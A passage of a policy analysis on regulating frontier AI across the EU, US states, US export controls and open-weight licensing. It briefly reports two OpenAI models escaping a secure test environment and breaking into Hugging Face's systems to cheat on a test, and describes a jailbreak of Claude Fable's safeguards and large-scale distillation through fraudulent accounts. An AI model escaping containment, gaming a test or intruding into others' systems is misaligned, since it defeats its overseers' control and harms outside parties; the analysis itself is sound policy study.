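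The Office is also small. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported a staff of 145, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. If the safety team were split evenly among fifteen leading developers, each developer would be covered by two or three people. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff for 2027, subject to the budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can also use outside experts, including a 60-person scientific panel that the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes as independent.

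Even with more staff, regulators would face political pressure over fining American companies. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay a big price. If such threats make officials hesitate, p in the formula falls even for companies with plenty of European assets.

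### A provider with nothing in Europe

OpenAI and Google have offices, customers and bank accounts in Europe. A laboratory in Hangzhou may have none of these and may ignore the duty to appoint a representative. The Commission could still fine it but would struggle to collect the money, as Italy would have struggled to collect from DeepSeek's operators.

Laws on foreign goods usually make an importer or distributor responsible, and the AI Act does the same for AI systems. But the law firm Freshfields points out that the Act has no such roles for general-purpose models. If a German cloud company hosts a Chinese model and the developer ignores the AI Office's letters, the Office cannot hold the cloud company responsible as an importer.

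The Office has more options if the Chinese developer also runs a chatbot, because it supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The EU's general law on market surveillance lets authorities order internet companies to restrict access to a website as a last resort against a serious risk. The Office could probably use this power to block the chatbot, so q might be quite high for a hosted service, but it is close to zero for weights that people have already saved.

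### Harm before release

A market rule may not help if a model does damage before anyone sells it. In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of a secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that they did this to cheat on the test, and that one of them was Sol, the company's flagship. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented.

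The European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) generally exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model is on the market. If an unreleased American model escaped and harmed patients by shutting down a Spanish hospital, EU law would mostly not have applied to the model, because nobody had yet offered it to Europeans. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which describes a planned trial much better than an escape.

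The exemption may not cover new tests of a model that is already on the market, so the developer might still have to report serious incidents. The Commission also treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a service it provides to others. This might include an unreleased model that a developer uses to write most of the code for its European products. The duty to notify the Commission about a systemic-risk model can begin during development, but it is unclear how this duty fits with the exemption, and the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

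None of these rules would let the AI Office approve or refuse the test itself. The authorities in Washington and in California, where OpenAI is based, were better placed to do so, but neither required permission for the test.

### The state laws in California, New York and Illinois

California requires some information about models before release. Senate Bill 53 places its main duties on developers that pass its training threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must give California summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must also report critical safety incidents, but a loss of control counts as one only if it kills or injures somebody. The Hugging Face breach may therefore have fallen outside the reporting duty, which would help explain why OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law.

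New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue threshold and will apply from January 2027. Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315, which the accounting firm KPMG describes as based on the other two laws. Dunne notes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) that Illinois is the only American jurisdiction to require an independent audit of developers' safety practices.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Main duties | Timing |
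|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Developers training above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois, Senate Bill 315 | Developers of large frontier models | Published safety protocols, incident reports, independent audit | Signed in July 2026 |
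| EU, AI Act | Providers placing a model on the EU market, with more duties for systemic risk | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Enforceable since August 2026 |

A revenue threshold spares small companies but works badly against risks from abroad. A foreign laboratory could publish a very capable model, earn little from it and have none of the main duties in California. The EU avoids this problem by basing its threshold on the amount of computation used to train the model.

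Few if any frontier developers have their headquarters in Illinois, so the audit requirement will mainly burden companies in other states. The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden interstate trade excessively. The Supreme Court considered these limits in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from farms that kept breeding pigs in very small pens. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork but produce hardly any, so nearly all the farms that had to change were outside the state.

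The pork producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control conduct in other states. All nine justices rejected this argument. They disagreed about whether the law's burden on trade might still be too great relative to its benefit to California, and the producers lost five to four.

The Illinois audit rule looks fairly safe under this decision because it treats local and outside developers alike. A state licence for any model on sale to residents would also be fairly safe if it did the same. A state law that regulated training in Texas by a company with no customers in the regulating state would be more likely to be struck down, because the Court did not approve laws that directly govern business taking place wholly outside the state. Six justices also thought courts could still weigh a law's burdens against its benefits, so a particularly expensive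 rule might fail.

States have even less freedom to regulate foreign trade than interstate trade, because the Supreme Court has stressed that the country needs to speak with one voice abroad. A California rule aimed at Chinese models would likely be challenged in court, even if the same rule were lawful for models from Texas.

### The fight over preemption

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) notes that two attempts to preempt state AI laws had failed before the White House published its own framework in March 2026. The administration mainly objects that fifty different sets of rules would be hard to follow, especially for new companies.

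In December 2025 President Trump tried to pressure the states without going through Congress. Executive Order 14365 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected that a president cannot abolish state laws. He is right, but lawsuits and lost grants can persuade a state to repeal its own laws.

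The pressure appears to have worked in some places. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits the order with narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, and before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one based on notices. But the order did not stop the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. In July, the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, voted to consult on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that Butler's group also disputes that the agency has this power.

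In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of a national law. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have required developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In exchange, states would have been barred from regulating model development for three years, though they could still have regulated how people use the models. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and let state attorneys general enforce the new standards. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

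Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act is narrower than the administration's attempts at preemption. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would leave in place laws of general application and rules for businesses that use AI. On 19 November Trahan proposed a still narrower approach, "floor preemption", which would let a state law stand if it protected people better than the federal one. The new Democratic majority in the House will take up the matter in January 2027.

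If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling. Whole laws are harder to compare than single deadlines. A state might require a thorough audit but protect whistleblowers less well than Congress does, and somebody would have to decide whether the state's law was more protective overall. Licences add another difficulty because section 9(b) does not mention them. If a state granted a licence only after an outside audit, a developer would surely argue that the licence was in effect an audit requirement.

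The case for a ceiling depends partly on how much state laws differ. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS sees several states converging on published safety frameworks. KPMG suggests that this could create a national standard in practice without action by Congress. A large developer that already meets the Illinois audit requirement probably gains little from avoiding a similar one in New York. It would gain more from preventing another state from requiring a licence.

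A national law would still deal better with harm that crosses state lines. Revesz made the same argument about pollution. Suppose 5 percent of Illinois residents' exposure to harm comes from models made in Illinois, 60 percent from models made in other states and 35 percent from models made abroad. Illinois can set conditions for selling any of these models locally, but it cannot readily supervise training in California. Federal law could govern the training, testing and release of all the models made in the United States, which account for 65 percent of the exposure.

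For the remaining 35 percent, Congress would be in much the same position as the EU. It could act through the foreign developer's customers, its American assets and the American companies that host its models. If Congress kept the June draft's revenue threshold, a Chinese laboratory that published a frontier model and earned less than $500 million would not have to produce a safety framework.

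## Licensing hosted models: the US export order of June 2026

The US government has far more power over an American company that keeps its models' weights on its own servers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to let foreigners use its two newest models without a licence. Within hours the company switched both off for every customer, including Americans.

### From the order to its withdrawal

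Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as one underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, to a small number of partners for defensive work. It released Fable to the public with extra protection, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking).

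The order came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and Business Standard published its report as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or giving it to a foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

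Americans in the United States could still lawfully use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a person is, so it can't distinguish a French engineer in Boston from an American one. Because the order took effect immediately, the company cut off access for everyone.

| Date | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
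|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | Release to a small group of security partners |
| 12 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Still off | Licence exemption for listed partners |
| 30 June | Licence requirement lifted | Licence requirement lifted |
| 1 July | Back worldwide, with a stricter classifier | Back for a set of US organisations |

The exemption of 26 June also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later, he wrote in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model.

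Fable has been on general sale since then. In the second half of July, weeks after the licence requirement had ended, The National Law Review reported that only approved American institutions could use Mythos. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to extend access to its other partners, some of them foreign. Access to Mythos therefore seems to have still depended on the government's approval.

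### Why one letter was enough

Customers reach Fable through Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all American companies, and never receive the weights. The US government could therefore withdraw the model from Kenya without its government's help, whereas Italy could only make DeepSeek's website harder to reach. Lutnick's letter would have achieved little if Anthropic had published the weights, because export controls do not cover published models.

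The order was quick because it was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, can use such a letter to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. BIS does not have to publish the letter or invite comments first. It sent one to the chipmaker Nvidia in April 2025 about sales of its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge as a result. These letters usually concern particular buyers or countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of the June 2026 order unprecedented.

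The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications alongside BIS. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

People abroad had even less say in the decision. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but it had no formal role in deciding whether British users kept the model. Nobody abroad received notice of the order or had an obvious way to appeal against it. Some users abroad were defending computer systems, and Axios reported that the loss of the models had weakened American allies' cyber capabilities. The first organisations to get Mythos back were American.

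The best-known legal challenge came from Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. Legion told a federal court on 23 June that losing Fable had done it immediate and irreparable harm, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Export control law exempts most decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, so challengers must rely mainly on arguments such as Legion's, that the department had exceeded its legal powers. The department lifted the order a week later, and no court seems to have ruled on the question.

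### Whether using a hosted model is an export

American export rules cover software and technical information as well as goods. They also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If an engineer in Boston shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague, the law may treat this as sending the design to China.

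It is less obvious what Anthropic would be exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three possibilities: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

The weights fit the rules most easily because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the servers when somebody in Toronto asks Fable a question, so a control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that this might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

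Anthropic might also have exported technology through individual answers, for example if Fable wrote part of a controlled cyberattack tool for a foreign user. The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some cyberattack tools are controlled items. But the letter did not name any dangerous kind of answer. It restricted the whole model, including its use for tasks unrelated to controlled items.

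The Commerce Department therefore had to rely on the third possibility, that letting somebody use a model amounts to releasing it. This contradicted its past advice. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that BIS does not already have this power, though legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt.

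The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a laboratory sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If a competitor can reproduce much of a model's ability from enough answers, giving it access resembles a slow transfer of the technology.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares Fable to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, but the rules on deemed exports still exclude the finished program. BIS also said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. This argument seems strong for a lawyer in Toronto who asks Fable twenty questions a day. It is weaker for a laboratory that sends millions of questions through fake accounts, but a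 limit on volume would stop the laboratory without affecting the lawyer.

The department's two legal grounds also raised questions. The first was a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for that concern, but found no precedent for applying the regulation to all foreigners. The second was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires for using that power.

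Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible on its face. It is plausible as applied to model weights, but the critics have the better argument about ordinary use over a network, unless Congress changes the law.

### The 2025 rule on weights and its replacement

When Lutnick sent his letter, the government already had a rule on model weights but had decided not to enforce it. The Biden administration had issued this rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. It required a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had used more than 10²⁶ operations (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). Officials would refuse applications by default, except for exports to a short list of allied countries.

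The rule could also apply to models that no American had worked on. Under its "foreign direct product" provision, weights trained anywhere came under American export law if the training took place in a facility built around American chips. An Emirati company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi, for example, might have needed Washington's permission to send the weights to a data centre in India. Nearly all large data centres outside China use American chips, so one government's export law would have covered most of the world's closed frontier models.

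In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the announcement was itself a rule that officials should have submitted to Congress. Enforcing the old rule would not have stopped anyone from using Fable, because the weights never left Anthropic's control.

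The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it removed the control on weights and the provision on models trained abroad. The United States therefore no longer has a general licence requirement written specifically for model weights, although BIS can still send another letter.

The new rule targets chips that foreign companies use remotely. A Chinese developer that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can rent time on them in Malaysia. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of what BIS calls total processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's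 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that data centres already providing this much have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The new rule on remote access to chips has a somewhat stronger legal basis than the June order, because it licenses physical chips that cross a border. If the owner later rents the chips to a Chinese developer, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs permission. But BIS previously advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the new rule. The Remote Access Security Act has still not become law.

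The November rule may also reduce imported risk more than licensing American developers could, because if it works, it will slow the training of foreign models that no American authority reviews. It does not settle whether a foreigner who uses a hosted model receives an export.

### The security case and the missing standards

Rozenshtein summarised the fullest account of the government's reasoning, which came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI. A trusted partner, which the press identified as Amazon, had found a way to get round Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Anthropic refused and the export order was a reluctant last resort. Kessler told Congress that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks.

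The concern behind this is sensible. Fable is Mythos with filters, so a method for bypassing all the filters would give anyone with an account a very capable hacking tool.

Anthropic denied that the jailbreak did this. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to other models, and every one it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which usually publishes its models' weights. If those tests are right, foreign attackers could have used a Chinese model to get whatever help the order denied them.

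Anthropic had an interest in this result. Its tests also covered only what the reported method had revealed, while officials may have worried about what a better method would reveal. But Anthropic says that government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency order. Within two days, more than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

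The critics mainly complained that nobody knew the rules. The four members of Congress asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but says it should do so under a statute with a fair and transparent process. The company received no details of the concern with the order, and only oral evidence afterwards.

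Without published standards, outsiders had trouble telling a safety decision from a punishment. The administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. But the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. It was reasonable to keep the method of a working jailbreak secret for a few weeks, since describing it publicly would help attackers, but this did not justify withholding the criteria for judging it.

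The end of the episode looked a lot like licensing. Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99 percent of cases, though it expected the classifier to reject harmless programming requests more often too. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that Lutnick then announced that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". A published licence would have listed such conditions for other developers to read.

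When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models. His answer is better evidence for the Center for American Progress's claim of de facto licensing than the sequence of events alone. Kessler also described the restrictions as a step towards objective standards for the whole government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). The August framework, which might contain such standards, remained secret into the autumn.

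### Reactions abroad

At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned at a lunch with President Trump that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, this would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them. Industry sources made a similar point in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). One said that foreign customers would now find it harder to commit to buying American AI, which the administration has a programme to promote abroad.

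On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised that businesses could run it on their own hardware. The next day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its own model as free of the risk of export controls. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats all three announcements as responses to the order. The order may have prompted the advertising, but training and releasing a large model takes longer than two days.

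Governments had also begun to worry about dependence before the order. Earlier in June, the European Commission had proposed its Cloud and AI Development Act to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers, and Britain had recently launched a fund for domestic AI companies. The order gave supporters of these plans a very good example of the risk, but it did not provide a frontier model to replace foreign ones. A "sovereign" model may also be built on another developer's weights, as with K2 Think and SEA-LION.

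There is little evidence that customers switched. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the rise of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, from under 2 percent of tokens in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise came before June, and low prices explain much of it. Showing that the order caused a switch would require comparing foreign customers with similar American ones before and after 12 June, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison. It would also be difficult to make, because the order cut off the American customers too.

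Foreign businesses can at least prepare for the next order. AI companies' standard contracts often excuse the provider if a government stops the service, while the customer usually still has to pay (Solicitors Journal, 2026). A large customer might negotiate a right to leave or a lower fee, but a small clinic in Nairobi probably can't. Its safest course is to avoid relying on a single model for anything essential.

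### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to keep powerful software from foreigners. In the 1990s it restricted exports of strong encryption, which makes messages unreadable to anyone without the key, partly because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. American companies often made two versions of their products. A web browser typically used 40-bit keys in the export edition and 128-bit keys in the domestic one. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the domestic edition had 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, times as many for an eavesdropper to try.

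US export controls on encryption failed because strong encryption was already available abroad. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP, released in 1991, spread over the internet, and prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. According to Solicitors Journal, the restrictions hurt American companies without any real benefit to national security. The government relaxed most of them in 2000.

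The encryption disputes did not fully settle whether the government can control the export of intangible code, although Tech Policy Press's *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* says they did. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that encryption source code was protected speech, but it withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the courts had finished. A developer who publishes code or weights may still have a free speech argument, but the customer of a hosted model receives neither the code nor the weights.

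The comparison also fails for a more practical reason. One copy of PGP abroad was enough to defeat the controls, because anybody could copy it and run it on a home computer, but no customer had a copy of Fable. The government could also change its mind about Fable, as it did after eighteen days, whereas it could not recall copies of PGP that people had already installed. Solicitors Journal adds that frontier models usually need data-centre hardware, so even a thief with the weights would need a lot of money to run them. That protection is weakest against foreign governments, which have data centres and are among the attackers officials fear most.

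Hosted models become more like encryption as other developers catch up. CAISI judged in May 2026 that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind the frontier, and in July that GLM-5.2 was comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. If other developers' models gain dangerous hacking skills after the same delay, an order that keeps a hosted model from foreign attackers gives defenders roughly six to eight months before attackers can download something similar.

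## Licensing open-weight models

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. British and American government evaluators tested the model in the meantime, and NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the deadline. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, they found that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given initial access, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping. The two governments could not do much with these findings, because Moonshot is in Beijing and did not need their permission to publish the weights.

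### What happens after publication

Suppose a government licenses the publication of such a model and regrets it a month later.

A regulator can revoke an open-weight model's licence and order the developer to take the files down, but by then other people will have copied them to other websites and their own drives. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, say open-weight models come with "no undo button". Hugging Face, an American company, would probably obey an American order to delete its copies, but ModelScope, the equivalent site run by Alibaba, might not. In 2023 somebody put Meta's first LLaMA model on a file-sharing network about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers. Meta's takedown requests removed some of the copies.

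The government cannot make the developer of an open-weight model monitor it for misuse, because people who run the model on their own machines send the developer no data about how they use it. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, concluded that developers who publish weights can no longer control their users or see what those users do. The developer can release a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, so an attacker who prefers the old version can keep using it.

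Size limits this freedom somewhat. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *On Kimi K3* by the blogger thezvi. If each takes half a byte, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes and need at least 18 Nvidia H100 chips just to hold them in memory. Most people who want to use K3 will therefore rent machines or use a company that hosts it. A licence could require that company to identify its customers, keep records and cut off attackers. But smaller models can run on a user's own laptop, without a hosting company to do any of this.

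People who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Özcan and colleagues add that users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident when they adapt a model to their own needs. A licence condition requiring a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore restrains only people who use the model unmodified.

By August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, according to AI Frontiers. Reviewing each modified version of Qwen for one hour would take an authority about 100 staff-years. Nearly all are presumably harmless, but the authority would have to find the dangerous ones before it could decide which to review. The original developer's terms of use don't help much. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms prohibited.

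### The decision before release

An authority can license a hosted model provisionally and withdraw it if something goes wrong. It cannot use this kind of trial and error with an open-weight model, so its control over the risks depends almost entirely on what it decides before release.

Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a model is dangerous, and a dangerous model does 10 units of harm a month. If the authority notices the danger after two months and has a hosted model switched off, the expected harm is 0.1 × 20 = 2. If the weights are public and the harm continues for two years, it is 24. A benefit of 10 would justify approving the hosted model but not publishing the weights. (Publishing may also bring larger benefits, which would change the answer.)

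An authority could reduce this uncertainty by making the developer host the model first. Moonshot did this voluntarily with K3, but for only about eleven days. The authority could require six months and examine how people had misused the hosted version before deciding whether to allow the weights to be released. Özcan and colleagues propose something similar, with developers opening a model further as they demonstrate that it is safe.

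The first government to allow a model's weights to be published decides for all the others. A British authority could review a model well, refuse it a licence and find it on Hugging Face the next day because another country had approved it or had no rule. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so at present China has most of this power.

China has begun to use it. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed additions to the country's list of export-controlled technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need an export licence for the weights of a large model if it passed any one of these thresholds:

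- 10²⁶ operations in training
- two trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on a public ranking

No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the first threshold, but K3 and three others had reached the second. The draft would not cover weights that are already public, which gives developers a reason to publish before the rule becomes final.

In the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. It is unclear whether uploading weights to a public website counts as an export. However, the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. Later in October, Moonshot said it planned to publish the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 4 November, during this interim period.

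The draft does almost the opposite of the American order against Anthropic. That order restricted a hosted model, while export law did not restrict published weights. According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, China would control weights but leave access through websites and apps unrestricted. ChinaTalk attributes the Chinese controls to concerns about intellectual property and state security. Officials with those priorities might block the release of a harmless model full of trade secrets and allow the release of one that mainly endangers foreigners.

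### Whether a ban would achieve anything

Other governments could still ban a model after its publication. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who thinks an American ban would be useless because people share weights around the world "in minutes". Peng says a ban would stop American companies and researchers, but bad actors abroad would still download the files.

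MacCarthy disagrees. He argues that an attacker still has to find the weights on a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers from a company such as Amazon, and that an American ban would cover both. It would also drive a dangerous model underground, where ordinary people and companies would be reluctant to look for it. He compares this to bans on guns and child sexual abuse images, which some criminals ignore but which he thinks few people would call pointless.

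Peng slightly exaggerates the speed, since copying 1.4 terabytes over a fast office connection takes about three hours. But MacCarthy underestimates the alternatives. An attacker can download the files from a website outside the United States and rent machines in a third country. Renting 18 chips at $3 an hour each would cost $54 an hour, which a criminal gang can afford. Even an American cloud company may not know which model a customer is running on a rented machine.

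The disagreement comes partly from considering different harms. Some harms, such as cheap fraud or fake sexual images of classmates, grow with the number of users. If a ban deters 95 percent of the people who would have used a model for these purposes, it probably prevents most of the harm, even though the most determined users remain. MacCarthy's comparison with other illegal goods works well for harms of this kind.

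Other harms need only one successful user. Suppose 100 groups would use a model to try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 2 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. These groups would already be breaking much more serious laws, so perhaps the ban deters only 20 of them. The chance then falls to 80 percent. Peng's objection is much stronger for this kind of harm, which frontier licensing is mainly meant to prevent.

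A ban burdens the people who obey it. American companies now use Chinese models for much of their routine work, and some of their security staff use open models to find flaws. A ban could leave those staff worse off while barely inconveniencing foreign attackers.

The US government might not have the power to impose a licensing requirement on open-weight models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reviews the legal tools that officials mentioned after K3's launch. Putting K3's developer, Moonshot, on the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a licence, would not stop Americans from downloading the model. The main law on economic emergencies exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout expects rules on services and transactions to survive in court more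 easily than rules on files.

Congress could pass a new law, but it would have to account for the First Amendment's protection of free speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights as such, but still classifies restrictions on open release as a prior restraint, a block on publication in advance that American courts rarely allow. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. In practice this would probably mean published criteria, short deadlines and a quick appeal to a judge, none of which Anthropic got in June.

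### Points of control

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, takes a position between MacCarthy's and Peng's. He accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but thinks export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". There are several chokepoints a government could use, and the most useful ones come before publication.

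The earliest point of control is the supply of chips for training, which the American rule of November 2026 on remote chip rental restricts. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, in Tom's Hardware, relays a report that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had delayed releases because it could rent fewer advanced chips in Asia. This is some evidence that such controls slow developers down, though DeepSeek is responding by moving to Huawei's chips. Chip controls are also indiscriminate, because they restrict the training of good medical models as well as dangerous models.

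Developers of hosted models can also try to stop others from distilling them. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building K3 partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Stout argues that the company selling access is best placed to prevent this, since it can see accounts, payments and patterns of questions. But distillation is hard to detect when it is spread across many accounts. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed.

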